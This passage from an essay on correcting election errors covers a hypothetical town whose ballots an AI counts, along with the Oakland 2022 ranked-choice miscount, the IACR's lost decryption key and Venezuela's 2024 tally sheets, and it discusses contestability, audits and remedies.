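| The AI included every ballot | Find the missing ballots and count them | Ballots lost for good equal or outnumber the lead |
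| The AI read each ballot correctly | Enlarge the sample, up to a full hand count | Never, if the paper is safe |
| The AI applied the stated rule | Apply the right rule to the same readings | Never |
| The town published the result the AI computed | Publish the result in the archive | Never |

The council has to adopt these rules before anyone knows who they will help. Suppose its members want the footbridge and can decide, after seeing the hand count, whether to accept it or hold a new vote. They will accept the count if the footbridge won and call a new vote if it lost. Each step looks cautious, but if the footbridge has a 50% chance in each vote, this raises its overall chance to 75%.

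The auditor can handle the remedies that involve only counting, but a county judge should decide whether the town votes again. Officials who ran the count are a poor choice to apply the rule because they may have to find against themselves. In Weston County, Wyoming, critics accused the clerk of counting ballots full of errors and refusing to acknowledge the mistake. The county got a new clerk only after two years of investigations (Kudelska, 2026, *Weston County has a new election clerk after two years of investigations*).

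### Detecting an error and recovering from it

A town may be able to tell that a result is wrong without being able to correct it. *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) examines this problem in touchscreen machines that print a voter's ballot. Suppose a hacked machine changes 5% of the votes, one voter in ten checks the printout carefully, and half of those who check notice if their vote was changed. Then one voter in 400 will complain.

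None of these voters can prove anything, because nobody else saw what they touched on the screen. If officials void the election whenever one voter in 400 complains, a few liars can void any election. If officials investigate and find that the machines did fail, they still have no record of what the voters chose, so they can only hold the vote again. Appel and colleagues point out that a new vote costs money, may leave an office empty, damages trust and may attract different voters. If it uses the same machines, it may fail in the same way.

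Strong software independence requires that officials can correct a wrong outcome, but not that they can show the public why the correction is right. Appel and colleagues therefore define three further properties:

- A voting system is contestable if, whenever a software fault changes the outcome, the system can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy.
- It is defensible if, whenever the reported outcome is correct, officials can produce convincing public evidence of that, whatever malfunctions occurred.
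- It is strongly defensible if officials can also correct a wrong outcome, with public evidence, from the ballots and records of the same election.

The town's paper ballots protect the losing side against a false result (contestability) and protect a true result against false alarms (defensibility). The auditor can show observers ballot 4,402 beside the AI's log line, and if a rumour spreads that the AI invented 500 votes, the clerks can count the paper in public. Appel and colleagues consider hand-marked paper the only practical technology known to provide both protections, provided that officials can show that nobody tampered with the ballots in storage.

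A consultation can let residents prove some errors but not others. If the relay's records are open to inspection, a resident with a signed receipt can prove that her comment never reached the AI. But if she believes the AI ignored her point about the ramp, she can't prove this to anyone unless the organiser lets her see the labels on her own response. The organiser also can't refute a false complaint without showing those labels.

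### A wrong winner in Oakland

In November 2022, voters in one district of Oakland, California, ranked three main candidates for a seat on the school board. Alameda County, which ran the count, certified Nick Resnick as the winner on 8 December. On 28 December, it admitted that its counting software had the wrong setting.

*Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune, 2023) reconstructs the error. If a voter left the first rank blank or wrote in another name, the software should have moved the next choice up, but it left the ballot out of the first-round count. This affected 235 ballots. Without them, Mike Hutchinson had 8,112 first-round votes to Pecolia Manigo's 8,153, so the software eliminated him. The correct figures were 8,227 and 8,190, so Manigo should have been eliminated instead. Hutchinson would then have beaten Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165.

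The fourth claim in the town's table failed because the software had applied the wrong rule. An auditor who only compared ballots with the machine's readings could have found every reading correct.

Two groups that promote ranked voting, FairVote and the California Ranked Choice Voting Coalition, found the mistake while auditing the results, according to Ballotpedia's *Oakland Unified School District, California, elections (2022)*. Hutchinson's campaign had not challenged the count (SFist, 2022), and a candidate in third place had little reason to, so a procedure that waits for the loser to complain would have missed the mistake.

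The setting was easy to change, but replacing the declared winner took another ten weeks. Only a court could overturn a certified result, according to KALW's *Trial to decide OUSD board election* (2023), and Resnick's lawyer said he knew of no law that let the county count again. Oakland North (2023) noted that the county's website still showed Resnick ahead on 4 January. Resnick took office on 9 January and resigned on 21 February. In a statement quoted in KTVU's *OUSD has vacancy after election snafu*, he said he could have fought on for months, but that doing so would have used "precious public funds" and prolonged the uncertainty. A judge declared Hutchinson the winner on 6 March.

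This could drag on without anyone disputing the facts because the law had made the result final before the outsiders finished checking. The town can avoid that by publishing the AI's readings at once and keeping the result provisional for a fixed period, during which the clerk must act on any error the auditor confirms.

McCune also gives a reason to settle the details of the counting rule before a dispute. A 2021 council race in Portland, Maine, ended in a tie at 8,529 votes each, and Roberto Rodriguez won after a hand recount and a concession. If Portland had treated ballots with two names at one rank as Minneapolis does, the software would have put Brandon Mazer ahead by 8,552 to 8,539, so anyone choosing the rule after the tie could have decided who won. In Oakland, by contrast, Hutchinson won under every American rule that McCune tried.

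### The cryptologists' lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) is an academic society for people who study codes and encryption. In autumn 2025, its members voted online for three directors and four officers using Helios, an end-to-end verifiable voting system. Three trustees each held part of the key, and opening the result required all three parts, so no two trustees could learn the outcome or anyone's vote on their own. One trustee permanently lost his part, so the result could not be opened.

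Nobody could ever count the encrypted votes, although they were intact and no one suspected a false result. The IACR (2025) voided the election and announced a new one, from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and electoral roll. Members could confirm the cause on a public page that showed which trustees had supplied their parts of the decryption. Since no one had seen the result, no one could accuse the committee of voiding an outcome it disliked.

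The members had to spend a second month voting. Although the roll was the same, the society couldn't automatically include people who had opted out of emails from Helios, so those people had to opt back in.

The society also decided that any two of the three trustees would be enough in future. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, an election that needs all three keys fails about 5.9% of the time, while one that needs any two fails about 0.12% of the time. But two trustees can then collude, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). Another reader proposed requiring three keys out of five, which would stop any two trustees from colluding and would survive the loss of two keys. On the same assumption, the failure rate would be below one in 10,000, but the society would need to find five trustees.

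Dividing control so that everyone must take part also gives everyone a veto. The cryptologists' trustee made an honest mistake and had no result to hide, but if each campaign in the town had a padlock on the ballot store, the side that was ahead could pretend to have lost its key when the auditor asked for the paper ballots. So the by-law should let the judge have the lock cut in front of observers.

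### Venezuela's tally sheets

After Venezuela's July 2024 presidential election, the electoral council announced that Nicolás Maduro had won with 51.2% of the vote, but the tally sheets gave Edmundo González 67.1%. The opposition posted sheets from 81.7% of polling stations online. The council published no results by station and blamed a cyberattack.

Even with the missing sheets, the official result could not have been right. The Carter Center calculated in *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) that González led by 3,915,001 votes on the published sheets, while the remaining stations had only 3,576,544 registered voters. If every one of them had voted for Maduro, González would still have won by 50.2% to 47.8%. The Carter Center's observers also compared the opposition's typed figures with photographs of the sheets for 100 randomly chosen stations and found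 no differences. The original sheets they examined had the right security paper, signatures and codes.

The council could have corrected the announcement just by publishing the right totals. Instead, it cancelled three audits planned for after the vote. One of them would have compared a sample of the machines' memories with the central totals, the sheets and the paper receipts.

Maduro asked the supreme court to review the result. The court confirmed it in August with no opposition or independent observers present, and published no evidence. It then refused two other candidates' requests to annul its ruling. The court had also ordered the council to publish the results, but two years after the election the council still hadn't released them by polling station, according to Runrun.es' *A dos años del 28J* (2026). Maduro stayed in power until US forces captured him in January 2026. His vice-president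 has governed since then, and by early December no one had set a date for a new election, as The Rio Times' *Venezuela Ruling Party Vows to Accept Votes* (2026) reported.

More evidence would not have helped, because the bodies with the power to correct the result were the ones protecting it. No by-law can solve that problem where one side controls the courts. A town council may merely find it awkward to admit that the playground won, and in that case the county can make the correction hard to avoid. It can hold the building money until the auditor signs a verdict, then release it only for the project named in the verdict, so the council would have no money to build the footbridge instead. If the auditor hasn't finished within two weeks, the clerks count all the paper ballots in front of both campaigns.
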